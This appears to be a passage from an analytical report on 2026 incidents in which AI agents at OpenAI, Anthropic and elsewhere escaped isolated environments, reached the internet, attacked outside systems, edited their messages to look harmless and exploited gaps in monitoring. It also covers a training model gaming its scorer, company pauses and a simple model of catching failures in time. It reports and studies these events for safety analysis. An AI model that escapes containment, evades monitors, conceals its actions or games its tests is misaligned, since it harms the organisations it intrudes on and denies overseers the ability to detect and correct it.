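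During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company said the agents had escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws before training resumed. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, it also decided to train its most advanced models without internet access and gives them stored copies of web pages instead. The short wait had option value because OpenAI learned a lot from it.

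It is harder to judge how well the repairs worked. OpenAI said its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published results from a review they had done earlier in the year. It found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

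Anthropic's pauses were narrower. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company had stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. By then the tests and most of the training had resumed. Anthropic had added software that blocks an attempted escape before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike OpenAI's half-hour rule, this circuit breaker can stop an action that does immediate damage, provided it recognises the action.

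Anthropic had also corrected smaller problems before July. In February it noticed that a model in training had begun writing notes to a reviewer who didn't exist, a sign that it was learning to tailor its output to whatever was scoring it. The company went back to a saved version from before the behavior appeared and lost three days' work. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. These are good examples of early correction with little disruption, and Anthropic suspects they prevented worse incidents. It admits that reviewers had sometimes dismissed accurate warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms, so some of those tasks stayed in use.

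### Calls to slow down

Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for more coordination on the speed of AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a slower pace in an essay. Anthropic put safety ahead of speed on its own, and says it wants the whole industry to do so as soon as possible under an arrangement that outsiders can verify.

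A company that pauses alone may fall behind. OpenAI expects that many other models, including ones that anyone can download, will soon match its own in ability. This is a good argument against relying on one company's restraint, and it makes coordination more important. An agreement would also have to cover developers who haven't had a frightening incident of their own.

Another objection is that defenders need better AI too. Hugging Face says it used mostly its own AI tools to detect and analyse the attack. Slowing down would do harm if it deprived defenders of such tools while attackers kept improving theirs. But the pauses of 2026 affected the training and testing of new models and didn't take away existing tools. The objection would be stronger against a long halt, especially one that some developers ignored.

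Pausing tests also deprives developers of a way to discover what a model might do. All four incidents involved models without the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. So the companies had reason to make testing safer and then resume it, which is roughly what they did.

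### Did correction work?

On the hopeful reading, these incidents were the kind of manageable failure that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The known harm was small. The companies published embarrassing details, searched their records for similar cases, and stopped valuable work while they made repairs. They also began to learn why the models had done this. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks it could cheat at, and in simulations the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The versions Anthropic had released did not behave this badly in the same simulations. If cheating in training is a large part of the cause, developers can reduce that cheating without waiting for another break-in.

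The small harm is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agents were mostly not trying to do harm. At Hugging Face they were trying to pass a test. Most of them already had the answer but continued on the mistaken assumption that the test would also check how they had obtained it. They took what seemed useful for passing and little else. Agents with the same access and a different aim could have done much more harm in the days before OpenAI noticed them.

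People may have missed most of the warnings when they happened, and nobody knows how many remain undetected. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, mostly, it seems, after reviewing old records. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed nothing.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let f be the chance that a serious failure is one that nobody can correct, and d the chance that people notice a correctable failure and act on it before the next one. The chance that they act on at least one warning before the first uncorrectable failure is then

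d(1 − f) / [d(1 − f) + f]

If one failure in 100 is uncorrectable and people act on half of the others, this comes to 98%. If they act on only one in 20, it falls to 83%. If one failure in ten is uncorrectable and they still act on only one in 20 of the others, it is 31%. These values are invented, and the model assumes that f and d stay the same. More capable systems would probably raise f, since they could do more damage in a single failure, and would lower d if they became better at hiding. Acting on a warning also does not always work, as OpenAI found in September.

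There were already a few signs of concealment in 2026. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code in AISI's test, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. But many of the agents at OpenAI openly wrote down what they were doing, and some wrote that it was wrong. Monitoring software can use such notes only as long as models keep writing them honestly. Anthropic tries not to train models on their written reasoning, because this could teach them to hide what they are doing, but it found that it had accidentally trained some models this way.

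The hopeful reading would gain support if owners found incidents before the victims did, within minutes instead of weeks, or if new incidents did not repeat old faults. It would also gain support if more models stopped by themselves, as the newest of Anthropic's three did once it recognised that its target was real. But Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases, and even that model went further than the company wanted. The pessimistic reading would gain support if victims or later reviews continued to uncover most incidents, if repaired faults kept returning in new forms, or if investigators found agents altering records and avoiding monitors more often.

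A year without reported incidents could mean that the agents behaved well or that nobody caught them. Outsiders could help tell which by staging harmless escapes without warning the staff on duty, then counting how many the company noticed and measuring how long it took to stop them. If the company noticed 19 out of 20, the lack of reported incidents would be fairly reassuring, at least for escapes like those staged.
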